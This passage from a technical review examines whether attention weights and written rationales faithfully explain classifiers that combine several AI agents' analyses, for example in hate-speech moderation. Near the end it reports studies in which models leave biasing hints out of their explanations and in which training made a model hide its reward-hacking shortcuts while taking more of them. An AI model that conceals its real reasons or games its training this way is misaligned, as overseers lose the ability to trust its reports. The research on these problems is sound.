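The double bars denote length, and θᵢ is the angle between the rationale's vector and w. Suppose w has a length of 1 and the wording rationale's vector has a length of 5 but is almost at a right angle to w. Its own score can then be −0.2, while its weighted length is 3.0. If the context rationale's vector has a length of 4 and points the same way as w, its weighted length is only 0.4. Ranking by weighted length would again put the wording rationale first. Lengths are useful in the middle of a large network, where there is no single w to compare with. For a classifier with a linear head, the contribution is just as easy to calculate and includes the sign.

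### Nonlinear heads and additive heads

Many classifiers have a more flexible head with at least one nonlinear layer, so the score no longer splits neatly into contributions. Suppose the head takes the total of 0.73 from the hostel example, subtracts 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. The score is 0.23. Zeroing either the target rationale or the context rationale reduces the score to zero, because neither alone brings the total above 0.5. Each therefore appears responsible for the entire score. The paper *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that items with low attention can also contribute substantially because of the nonlinear steps in such networks.

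*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) lists these interactions among four problems with using attention weights to explain tissue classifiers. The weights also have no sign, and their relation to the final score is nonlinear, so a high weight does not guarantee that a patch drove the prediction. Finally, when there are several possible labels, such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant", the classifier uses the same weights for all of them, so a high weight does not show which label a patch supported.

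Their solution is to change the order of two steps. An ordinary head g takes the sum of the weighted vectors, while an additive head scores each weighted vector separately and then adds the scores:

ordinary: s = g(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ)

additive: s = Σᵢ g(aᵢvᵢ)

The function g can still be nonlinear and can produce a separate score for each label. Each item then has an exact, signed contribution to each label's score, though the contribution need not be proportional to the item's weight.

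Making the models additive barely reduced accuracy in their experiments. On a breast cancer dataset, the additive version of the standard attention model was 83.0% accurate, compared with 77.3% for the original. It was also slightly more accurate on lung and kidney cancer. Results for two other models were mixed, with the additive versions differing from the originals by up to 3.6 percentage points in either direction. The paper reports no error bars, and the breast cancer test set had only 129 slides, so the improvement there amounts to about seven slides.

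Javed and colleagues also compared both kinds of heat map from a single additive model with a pathologist's markings of cancerous regions. The additive contributions matched the markings better than the attention weights, scoring 0.42 against 0.36 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is evidence that the contributions are plausible. The case for their faithfulness is that the model adds them up to get its score.

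The paper states that these contributions are proportional to Shapley values, which is true if removing an item leaves the other weights unchanged. A linear head is a simple kind of additive head, and in the hostel example the Shapley values stopped matching the contributions once the weights were renormalised.

An additive head also limits what the classifier can learn. "They deserved it" is much worse if "they" refers to the victims of an attack than if it refers to a football team that has just won. If the target and context agents each provide only half of this information, an additive head cannot raise the score further for the combination. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint makes models less expressive, but found no practical case where it mattered.

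### Several heads or layers

Attention layers often compute several sets of weights in parallel. Each set is also called a head, confusingly, and has its own version of the vectors. With a linear final layer, the score still splits exactly. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse such a model, which averages the outputs of K attention heads. The contribution of rationale i is then

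(1/K) Σₖ aᵢₖ(wₖ·vᵢₖ)

where k numbers the attention heads. The trouble starts when someone averages the weights to get one number per rationale. Suppose there are two rationales and two attention heads. Both rationales have an own score of 2 in one attention head and 0 in the other. The first attention head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each rationale has an average weight of 0.5, yet their contributions are 0.9 and 0.1.

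In a sentiment model studied by Lopardo and colleagues, both the average and the maximum attention weight ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, but none of the other methods they tried did. Only two methods identified any words that counted against the predicted sentiment. One of them multiplies each vector vᵢ by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that vector. For a linear head with fixed attention weights, the gradient is aᵢw, so the product is exactly the contribution aᵢ(w·vᵢ).

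Stacking several attention layers is a bigger problem, because the encoded rationales can mix before the final weights apply. Suppose the final weights are 0.15 for wording, 0.15 for target and 0.70 for context, but an earlier layer has replaced the context vector with a blend of 40% context and 60% target. The target rationale then reaches the head with a total weight of 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the context rationale with only 0.28. An explainer that relied on the largest final weight would wrongly quote the context agent's text instead of the target agent's. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so this correction usually can't be made exactly. Similar mixing can happen before encoding if agents read one another's findings before writing, as they do in the sarcasm detector by Liu and colleagues.

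Attention flow, one attempt to trace influence through layers, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input to the output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the flows through items in one layer are Shapley values. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) disputes this because Shapley values are unique, whereas the same network can have several maximum flows. Even if the flows were Shapley values, they would divide up the total flow, not the score for the label. Flows are also never negative, so they could not identify a rationale that counted against the label.

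### A direct path from the input

Some classifiers also read the original post. With a linear head, this adds one more term:

s = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(w·vᵢ) + z·x

where x is the encoded post and z is another learned vector. The rationales' contributions are still exact, but they are no longer the full explanation. If the post itself added 3.0 to the score in the hostel example, the three rationales would account for only 0.73 out of 3.73, or about a fifth. The attention weights would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with nothing to show that most of the score came from elsewhere. The fake news classifier by He and colleagues has a direct path of this kind.

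### Separate weights and verdicts in an image detector

A recent detector of AI-generated images comes close to computing contributions explicitly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Falsify*, divide an image into tiles and smaller patches, on the principle that a single fake region is enough to prove the image fake. For each region, one part of the model computes an attention weight aⱼ, and a separate linear classifier gives a verdict ℓⱼ, which consists of scores for "real" and "fake". The model then combines them:

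ℓ = Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ

A region's weight measures how strongly it counts, and its verdict gives the direction. Combining the weighted verdicts is mathematically the same as applying a linear head to the pooled vector. In practice, however, anyone can inspect the verdicts, and training directly rewards combined verdicts that match the image's label.

A region's contribution can be calculated exactly and still rest on a poor verdict, even when the model judges each region separately. During training, every region inherits the label of the whole image, so the model can learn shortcuts based on the image as a whole. When Chen and colleagues added this weighting system to a simpler detector, average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.9%. It rose to 98.4% when they also swapped regions between images during training, which made the shortcuts less useful.

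The split is also less complete than the formula suggests. Before computing the weights and verdicts, the detector passes the regions through a layer that mixes information between them, so the verdict for one region may partly reflect another. The final label comes from another classifier, whose input is a blend of the pooled vectors for tiles and patches, so the products aⱼℓⱼ add up exactly to an intermediate score but not to the score that decides the label. A classifier for agents' rationales could avoid both problems by encoding each rationale separately and using the weighted sum of verdicts as its final score.

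## What experiments show about attention as explanation

In the hostel example, the rationale with the largest attention weight counted against the label. The example was invented, so it cannot show how often trained classifiers behave this way. Researchers began testing this in 2019, mostly on text classifiers that assigned attention weights to words.

Most of those early classifiers were small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a running summary, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. A classifier of agents' rationales weighs only a handful of items, and it can encode each rationale separately so that their vectors don't mix. Both differences affect how far the early results apply to agents.

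### Can the weights change while the prediction stays the same?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights would have produced the same prediction. They trained recurrent networks on film reviews, news articles, hospital notes and other texts, then changed each network's attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

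In one test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of a text 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held a large weight. In another, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). One network had rated a film review as clearly negative and put a high weight on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Across the datasets, it found very different weights for many texts in each one. The main exception was patients whom the network had identified as diabetic from their hospital notes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words strongly indicated diabetes, so moving attention off them changed the prediction.

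The weights in the hostel example can also be changed without changing the score. The original weights of 0.6 for wording, 0.3 for target and 0.1 for context give a score of 0.73. Weights of 0.453, 0.547 and 0 give the same score, but now the target rationale has the largest weight. However, the target rationale's contribution also rises from 0.45 to 0.82, and the context rationale's falls from 0.40 to zero. The classifier used only the original weights, and the existence of a second set that reaches the same score differently does not show that the original weights misdescribe the decision.

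Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made a similar objection and also pointed out how much freedom the search had. Film reviews in these experiments averaged 179 words, and the network reduced each review to one score. The attention weights must also sum to one, so in a review of average length, 177 of them can vary without changing the score, as long as none becomes negative. With three rationales, only one weight can vary in this way.

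Their other objection was that a network computes its weights using learned parameters, whereas the search bypassed those parameters and optimised the weights directly, one text at a time. Nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the weights it found. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to imitate the first network's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

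D(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where D is the distance between the two networks' predictions ŷ, and KL measures how far apart their attention weights α are. The number λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. One set of parameters has to work for every text, which is much harder than finding new weights for one text at a time.

The table shows their results on four datasets. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The last column gives the average difference between the adversary's weights and the original ones, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Each adversary shown is the most accurate of those with an average difference above 0.4.

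| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia (hospital notes) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Networks with quite different attention weights can be equally accurate. On film reviews, a more extreme adversary reached a difference of 0.615 and still had an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, pushing the difference to 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690. For a given difference in weights, the adversaries also matched the original predictions less closely than the weights from Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily attention can change. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from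 an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the original weights were informative. They built a simpler network that processes each word separately and forced it to use attention weights from other sources. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The original weights had therefore picked out words that help predict the label. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, since weights chosen by a well-informed person might have passed the same test. Wiegreffe and Pinter leave the question of faithfulness open, but they think the adversaries should worry anyone who treats attention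 as the only true explanation of a decision.

The column for equal weights suggests an easy check for a classifier of agents' rationales: retraining it with equal weights in place of the learned ones. If this does not lower accuracy, the classifier can perform as well without weighting some rationales more than others. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets for this reason. However, the original classifier may still have learned unequal weights, which would still scale its vectors, so the check cannot show whether a particular decision depended on them.

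### Does the decision depend on the most heavily weighted item?

Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) removed items from trained classifiers and renormalised the remaining attention weights. The classifiers predicted a question's topic or a review's rating from five or ten possible labels. Some assigned attention weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, which makes them the closest early match to a classifier with a handful of agents.

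Removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Redundancy weakens this as evidence against attention. As Serrano and Smith note, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Agents' rationales can be redundant in the same way. In the hostel example, the label stays "hateful" whichever rationale is removed, even though two of the three support it strongly.

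Changes in the predicted probabilities are more informative. The item with the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than a randomly chosen item, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar weights. But even when the top item's weight was larger by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. A large difference in weight is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in effect.

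Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared several orders of removal. A good order should put the items that matter first, so that the decision changes after few removals. One order followed the attention weights, and another followed the gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to a small change in each weight. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. Ordering items by the weight multiplied by the gradient often worked slightly better still.

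This fits the algebra for a linear head. With two labels, the gradient for a rationale's weight is proportional to the rationale's own score, so the gradient times the weight is proportional to the rationale's contribution. The weight alone leaves out the gradient, which was the more useful of the two factors in most of these networks.

Attention did better in networks that encoded each word separately, where it generally matched or beat the gradient order. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern when they compared attention weights with the gradients for the words themselves. Average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for networks that encoded each word separately.

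Those simpler networks are the better guide to agents whose rationales are encoded one by one. Some of the agreement between attention and gradients is built in, because a word's gradient includes its attention weight as a factor. But attention also correlated more strongly with the effect of removing a word, by about 0.375 on average, than it did in recurrent networks. In both comparisons, Jain and Wallace measured only the size of each effect, not its direction. A word that strongly opposed the prediction would count as important, so even a perfect correlation would not rule out the problem in the hostel example.

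### Do more varied encodings help?

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offered an explanation for why shuffling the weights often changes so little. If every item has the same vector, the weighted sum equals that vector whatever the weights are. Recurrent networks come close to this because each word's vector also reflects its neighbours. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity using conicity, which is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

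conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v̄)

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Conicity in the recurrent networks ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. Training new networks with a penalty on conicity reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy usually stayed close to that of the original networks, though on one question-answering dataset it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%.

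Shuffling the attention weights in the new networks changed the predictions much more, and the decision flipped after fewer removals. Agreement between attention and gradients mostly improved. On Amazon reviews, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.77, but on a task that compares pairs of sentences it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

Agents' rationales could have the same problem even if the classifier encodes them separately, because they all describe one post and the same language model may have written them in a similar style. Conicity is easy to calculate for their vectors, but the figures for words are a poor comparison because conicity depends partly on the number of vectors. A set of n vectors of equal length at right angles to one another has a conicity of 1/√n, which is about 0.07 for a review of 179 words but 0.58 for three rationales. A value of 0.6 would therefore be a warning sign for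 a long text, but for three agents it is close to what unrelated vectors would give.

More varied vectors also do not guarantee that a highly weighted vector supports the label. Two vectors that point in opposite directions are as different as possible, and one of them may count against the label.

### Does matching human judgement make attention faithful?

Mohankumar and colleagues also showed people which words each network had weighted most and asked which display explained the prediction better. People preferred the displays from the networks trained for variety in 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 99.0% of simple question-answering examples. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation had fallen from 28.6% to 3.1%, which probably made the displays look more sensible.

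These preferences measure plausibility. The original networks may have used the vectors at punctuation marks, since Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that vectors in such networks can summarise the whole text. Highlighting a comma would then correctly show where the network took its information from, but it would not help a reader see what that information was.

Some researchers train attention on words that people have marked as reasons, as in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. This may lead a classifier to rely on better reasons, but close agreement between its attention and people's choices cannot show that it has done so. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models whose attention differed greatly from the original weights, with little effect on predictions. Training attention to match human choices could likewise have little effect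 on how the classifier decides.

Suppose moderators agree that the target agent should matter most for a post, and training raises its weight to 0.7. If the encoder has also learned a vector for that agent's rationale with an own score of 0.1, the rationale contributes only 0.07. A context rationale with a weight of 0.2 and an own score of 4.0 contributes 0.80. The weights would match the moderators' view, but the decision would depend more on the context rationale. Asking the moderators whether the weights look right would not reveal this, so the contributions would have to be checked as well.

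### Can attention learn to predict the effect of removal?

Recent work on large language models treats attention as raw data that needs calibration. Only some of a model's many attention heads are informative about what it uses. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, a method that learns how far to trust each head. It scores a piece of the input, such as a sentence, as

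τᵢ = Σₕ θₕAᵢₕ

where Aᵢₕ is the attention that head h pays to piece i while the model writes its response, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of the input and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in total. After that, scoring a new example takes less time than running the model once.

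Two tests evaluated AT2. The first removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured the drop in the response's probability. The second checked whether the scores predicted the effects of other random removals. AT2 consistently beat a plain average of all heads. It performed about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average worked badly. The coefficients also transferred well from a general dataset to specific tasks.

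One experiment with AT2 comes fairly close to the case of agents' rationales. A reasoning model wrote out intermediate thoughts before answering, and AT2 scored how much each sentence of those thoughts influenced the answer. It did well there too. So attention can be a faithful guide to influence in written analyses, in the sense that it predicts the effect of removing parts of them.

However, AT2 gains its advantage by choosing among attention heads, and a classifier that gives each rationale a single attention weight offers no such choice. Multiplying every weight by the same positive coefficient leaves the ranking unchanged. A separate coefficient for each agent would be more flexible but could not adjust to each post. For example, the wording agent's rationale might support "hateful" when it reports a slur and oppose it when it reports none, but a fixed coefficient would give it the same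 sign both times.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, adapted AT2 to classifiers built from language models that choose a label without writing any text. They trained their method to predict how much the probability of the chosen answer would fall if a passage were removed. They then tested it against passages that people had marked as evidence, using 3,279 questions. For their largest classifier, Jeff-1.1-Large, the top-ranked passage was one of the marked ones at these rates:

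| Method | Top passage was marked by people |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9.9% |
| Attention at the final position, summed over heads | 15.6% |
| AT2 | 54.9% |
| Removing one passage at a time | 78.4% |
| Jevidence | 90.3% |

Jevidence learned from the effects of removing passages, yet it matched human choices better than removal itself. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues divided the questions by whether removing a single marked passage clearly lowered the probability of the answer. Where it did, Jevidence led by only 1.2 percentage points. It led by 20 to 30 points on the other questions, which included those with redundant evidence and those the classifier could answer without the document.

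When the classifier doesn't need the document, finding the marked passage helps a reader check the answer but misleads them about how the classifier made its decision. Cheng and colleagues say they aim to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the classifier. An explainer that used these scores could therefore quote a good reason for the answer that played no part in the decision.

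In another of their tests, classifiers judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct. The proposal was the right number, a wrong number or the letter "x". Jevidence continued to pick out the marked passages in all three cases, while the removal-based method did so much less often when the proposal was wrong or meaningless. A classifier could reject "x" without relying much on the report, so a faithful explanation might well have to change with the proposal. Stable performance is a strength in a search tool, but here it may be another sign that the scores do not follow the decision.

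### When evidence passes through intermediate text

The largest improvement from AT2 to Jevidence came from reading attention at positions just before the final one. Averaged over eight models, this change raised the rate at which marked passages ranked first from 63.1% to 83.5%. A model may already have processed much of the relevant information in the document before the final position, so attention measured there can fail to reflect that earlier step.

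Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found a clear case of this. They showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Every occurrence of a target letter should count equally. To measure how much the letter at each position actually affected the answer, they fitted the equation

y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

over many sequences. Here y is how strongly the model preferred the first target letter over the second, and xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i was the first target, −1 if it was the second and 0 otherwise. The fitted number wᵢ is the influence of position i, estimated from the model's behaviour without looking at its attention.

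When the models answered immediately, the last few letters had far too much influence. When they could reason in writing first, all the letters had almost equal influence. But in the four models whose attention Xue and colleagues measured, attention to the letters at the moment of answering hardly changed and stayed concentrated on the first and last ones. Someone relying on this attention would conclude that the models had ignored the middle of the sequence, when they had used it almost as much as the rest.

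In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models counted the letters again in writing and then attended to their written totals. This explanation is still tentative because the researchers chose the examples as illustrations and did not change the totals to see whether the answer would change. The mismatch between attention and influence holds even if the explanation is wrong.

Information can also take an indirect route when agents read one another's findings. If one agent summarises another's finding, removing the second agent's rationale at the last step would not show that agent's full influence, because the summary would still contain the finding.

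A researcher could also apply Xue and colleagues' method to agents by coding each rationale as supporting the label, opposing it or neither, and fitting the same equation over many posts. This would give each agent's average influence, which is useful for checking whether a classifier routinely ignores one of them. It would not explain the decision on any single post, and the influences of two agents that nearly always agree would be hard to separate.

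### When attention weights are usable evidence

Attention is most informative in a classifier that encodes each rationale separately, applies a single set of weights and uses no other information from the post to predict the label. The results for simple encoders suggest that a rationale with a much larger weight than the others is often among the more influential. With a linear head, the contribution formula gives the exact size and direction of its effect. When two weights are nearly equal, such as 0.36 and 0.33, an explainer has little reason to present one rationale as more important than the other.

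In a classifier with several attention layers, or with agents that read one another's work, the final attention weights are only an uncertain estimate of how much each piece of evidence influenced the decision. Calibration can improve this estimate, but only if researchers then test it by removing evidence and measuring the effect, not just by comparing it with human opinion.

Attention became popular as an explanation partly because reading the weights takes almost no computation, whereas removing thousands of words one by one is slow. This advantage mostly disappears with a handful of agents, because three rationales have only eight possible combinations, including the empty one, and five have 32. If the rationales are encoded separately, a classifier can reuse the vectors and run only its last layers on every combination, which takes a small fraction of the computation needed for the agents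 to write the rationales.

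## Whether the agents' texts carry the evidence the classifier uses

With only a few agents, a developer can calculate how much each rationale as a whole contributed to a score, but this does not show which sentence affected the score. An explainer will usually repeat the factual claims in the rationale, since they make the best explanation. But the classifier may have responded to something else in the text, the agent may not have used those claims to reach its view, or the claims may be false.

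### Verdicts and tone

In the hostel example, the target rationale had a weight of 0.3 and an own score of 1.5, so it contributed 0.45. Suppose it contains an observation, that "they" probably means the hostel's residents, and a verdict, that the post is clearly hateful. A developer deletes the verdict, encodes the observation alone and keeps the weight at 0.3. If the own score drops to 0.2, the contribution drops to 0.06. An explanation would still be right to credit the target rationale, but it would mislead if it quoted the observation, because most of the contribution depended on the verdict.

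This kind of label leakage harms the explanation but does not necessarily make the classifier less accurate, because an agent's verdict can be good evidence. A classifier that relied on verdicts would work rather like a panel vote.

Even after the verdict is deleted, the rest of the text can still reveal it. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, also called READER, to write a short rationale and then a verdict on whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. They removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales, encoded the remaining text with BERT and trained a logistic regression to predict READER's verdict. It was correct 99.82% of the time, compared with 99.97% when the label words were left in. Even where READER had judged a passage wrongly, the regression predicted its verdict from the masked rationale 97.8% of the time.

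One of their examples suggests how this happens. A person wrote a five-sentence story about a man's holiday in Florida, and both READER and GPT-5.2 mentioned its very simple sentences. READER described them as typical of casual writing and a sign of spontaneity, and correctly classified the story as human-written. GPT-5.2 compared the story to a template, called it bland and classified it as AI-generated. A reader can't infer the verdict from the simple sentences, which both models mentioned, but can infer it from words such as "spontaneity" and "bland".

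These results show that READER's rationales agree with its verdicts, but not that the evidence in the rationales produced those verdicts. A model that chose a verdict first and then wrote a rationale to match would score just as well. Su and colleagues likewise describe the test as a measure of predictiveness and alignment. In a separate test, READER was 95.3% accurate when it wrote a rationale first and 94.3% accurate when it gave only a verdict, so it can usually reach the right verdict without writing any evidence. To test whether the evidence affects the verdict when READER does write it, researchers would have to change the observations in a rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

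A classifier that reads agents' rationales does take those texts as input, but an encoder like BERT can pick up an agent's opinion from its tone. Training doesn't favor the facts over the tone if both predict the label equally well. READER is probably an extreme case, since a single model wrote every rationale in a fixed format to answer one yes-or-no question. A wording agent that only lists slurs would have less opportunity to reveal an opinion.

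### Arguing for both labels

One way to make verdicts less informative is to have a model argue for every label. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called G-Defense, which splits a news claim into smaller claims and retrieves five relevant sentences for each from unverified reports. GPT-3.5 then writes two short texts about each smaller claim, one arguing that it is true and one that it is false. GPT-3.5 is prompted not to name the label. A trained classifier uses both sets of texts to rate the original claim.

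Every claim comes with an argument for "true" and one for "false", so the presence of either is no evidence about the claim, and the classifier has to compare the two. Wang and colleagues assume that the correct side will usually have better evidence and so produce a sounder, more informative text.

On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, the full system had an average F1 of 65.7 out of 100. This fell to 55.9 when GPT-3.5 wrote a single explanation based on its own analysis, and to 55.8 when it argued both sides without the retrieved sentences. On claims from PolitiFact, which have six possible labels, the same changes reduced F1 from 32.1 to 29.5 and 29.3. The competing arguments and the retrieved evidence therefore both help the system, although we can't tell from these averages what determined the label it gave any one claim.

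Tone can still leak the label in this design. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training data included similar claims. If the model learned from that data that a claim is false, it may word the argument that it is false more confidently, and the classifier could learn to choose the more confidently worded text without comparing the evidence.

The explanation also omits some of the classifier's input. After the classifier predicts a label, a language model uses that label to judge each of the smaller claims. The system then removes the arguments that disagree with those judgements, so the reader can't see both sides of the comparison that was supposed to decide the label.

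### Which sentences the classifier needs

A more direct approach is to delete sentences and see what changes. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, apply this to rationales about possible misinformation, which often contain more than ten steps. They define the contribution of step l as

Δₗ = log P(y | x, E) − log P(y | x, E without step l)

where x is the claim, E is the full rationale, y is the predicted label and P is the probability that a language model gives to that label. A positive Δₗ means that the step supports the prediction. A rationale counts as unnecessary to the extent that its steps contribute nothing or work against the prediction. In rationales that came with a correct label, an average of 42.85% of the steps had a negative contribution.

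To measure sufficiency, Wang and colleagues rank the steps by contribution and find the smallest number, κ, of top-ranked steps that can support the prediction without the others:

log P(y | x, top κ steps) ≥ 0.99 × log P(y | x, E)

Only about 2.8% of correct rationales passed with two steps, and about 12.9% with four or fewer. Some rationales may have failed even though a few steps supported the label almost as well as the whole text. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by 0.99 sets the threshold slightly above the full rationale's own probability. If the full rationale gives the label a probability of 0.900, the selected steps alone must give it at least 0.901.

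They then used these measurements to choose training data. Three large models wrote 948,000 rationales for 316,000 claims, and the researchers kept about 200,000. Their method, LonsRex, favours rationales with a high average contribution per step and few steps that contribute negatively. It also scores a rationale higher when its best three steps cannot match the full rationale, because the remaining steps are then less likely to be padding. Another score favours types of checks, such as examining the source, that matter in several models' rationales for the same claim.

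The selection improved accuracy on all four test sets. On one, a small model trained on the selected rationales was 92.3% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the same model trained on 598,000 rationales chosen only for having the right label. The researchers also had another language model rate the new models' rationales for qualities such as informativeness and readability, but those ratings cannot show whether the new models' verdicts depend on the steps they write.

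The definition of contribution is useful for a system of agents because it measures what a step does for the model that reads it, not for the model that wrote it. A developer could delete one sentence from the target agent's rationale, encode the rest and run the classifier again. However, a high score would not prove that the classifier had used a fact, because a sentence that simply states the verdict would probably score highest of all. The developer would need to remove verdicts first, or compare each fact with a false one written in the same tone. (Some ways of scoring explanations correct for leakage, as a later section describes.)

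### Whether a rationale gives the agent's own reasons

Even if the classifier responds to the fact an agent cites, that fact may not have led the agent to its view. In an earlier example, the target agent reacted to the author's username but wrote about the post blaming newcomers. Experiments on language models suggest that such cases are realistic.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one experiment, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it. Across their experiments, the researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias of this kind, and only one mentioned the bias.

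Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but still leave a lot out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The method is easy to adapt to agents by changing only the username on a post and checking whether the rationale changes without mentioning the name.

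Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look inside the model instead. They ask it to classify a text and explain its answer, then list the concepts in the explanation, such as "business" for a news article. For each concept, they find a matching direction in the model's internal vectors, remove it and check whether the probability of the chosen label changes. The faithfulness score is the share of listed concepts that turn out to influence the prediction. (As printed, the formula counts a concept when removing it *raises* the probability, which appears to be a slip in the sign.)

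For correctly classified news articles, the average score was 54.6% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 96.0% for the middle one and 74.0% for the largest. For legal texts, it ranged from 53.0% to 94.8% across four models. So a developer cannot assume that a larger agent will give its real reasons more often.

Bhan and colleagues also tested questions that need an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. When the largest Gemma 2 model answered correctly, its explanation included the right intermediate fact, such as Ingmar Bergman, 77.8% of the time, but the researchers detected that fact inside the model only 64.9% of the time. The model may have skipped the step in some cases and added it to the explanation afterwards, though the researchers' method may also have missed some facts.

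Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, meaning ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the written reasoning made the model mention them less often.

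Agents could develop the same habit if developers reward them for rationales that look appropriate. An agent penalised for citing usernames might stop mentioning them but still be influenced by them. Its rationales would look better but reveal less, and the classifier's weights and contributions would not show the difference.

### False statements about the input

A rationale can also describe the input incorrectly. READER correctly classified an AI-written review of cat food that praises the food as safe for a cat with allergies and mentions the writer's healthy pets. Its rationale describes a slight inconsistency between praising the taste and emphasising convenience, but the review mentions neither. Checking only the label would have missed this error.

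*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) studies such errors in models that judge whether memes are harmful. It distinguishes two kinds. In a visual hallucination, the rationale describes something that is not in the image. In a safety attribution hallucination, the rationale gives a wrong account of why the meme is harmful or harmless, even if the description is accurate. For example, it may correctly call a meme harmful but name the wrong target. In the hostel example, a context agent could correctly report that the post is about an arson attack but claim that it mocks the firefighters, and the post would still be labelled "hateful", but for the wrong reason.

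To measure visual hallucination, Wang and colleagues split each rationale into small factual statements and used an automated verifier to check them against the image. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to reason and then judge, the image supported 69.1% to 80.6% of its statements, depending on the dataset. Higher classification accuracy often came with a lower share of supported statements. On a set of memes about women, a method that lets the model zoom in on the image raised accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8% but lowered that share from 80.6% to 74.1%. There were exceptions, such as another method of this kind that improved both figures for a smaller model on memes about LGBTQ+ topics.

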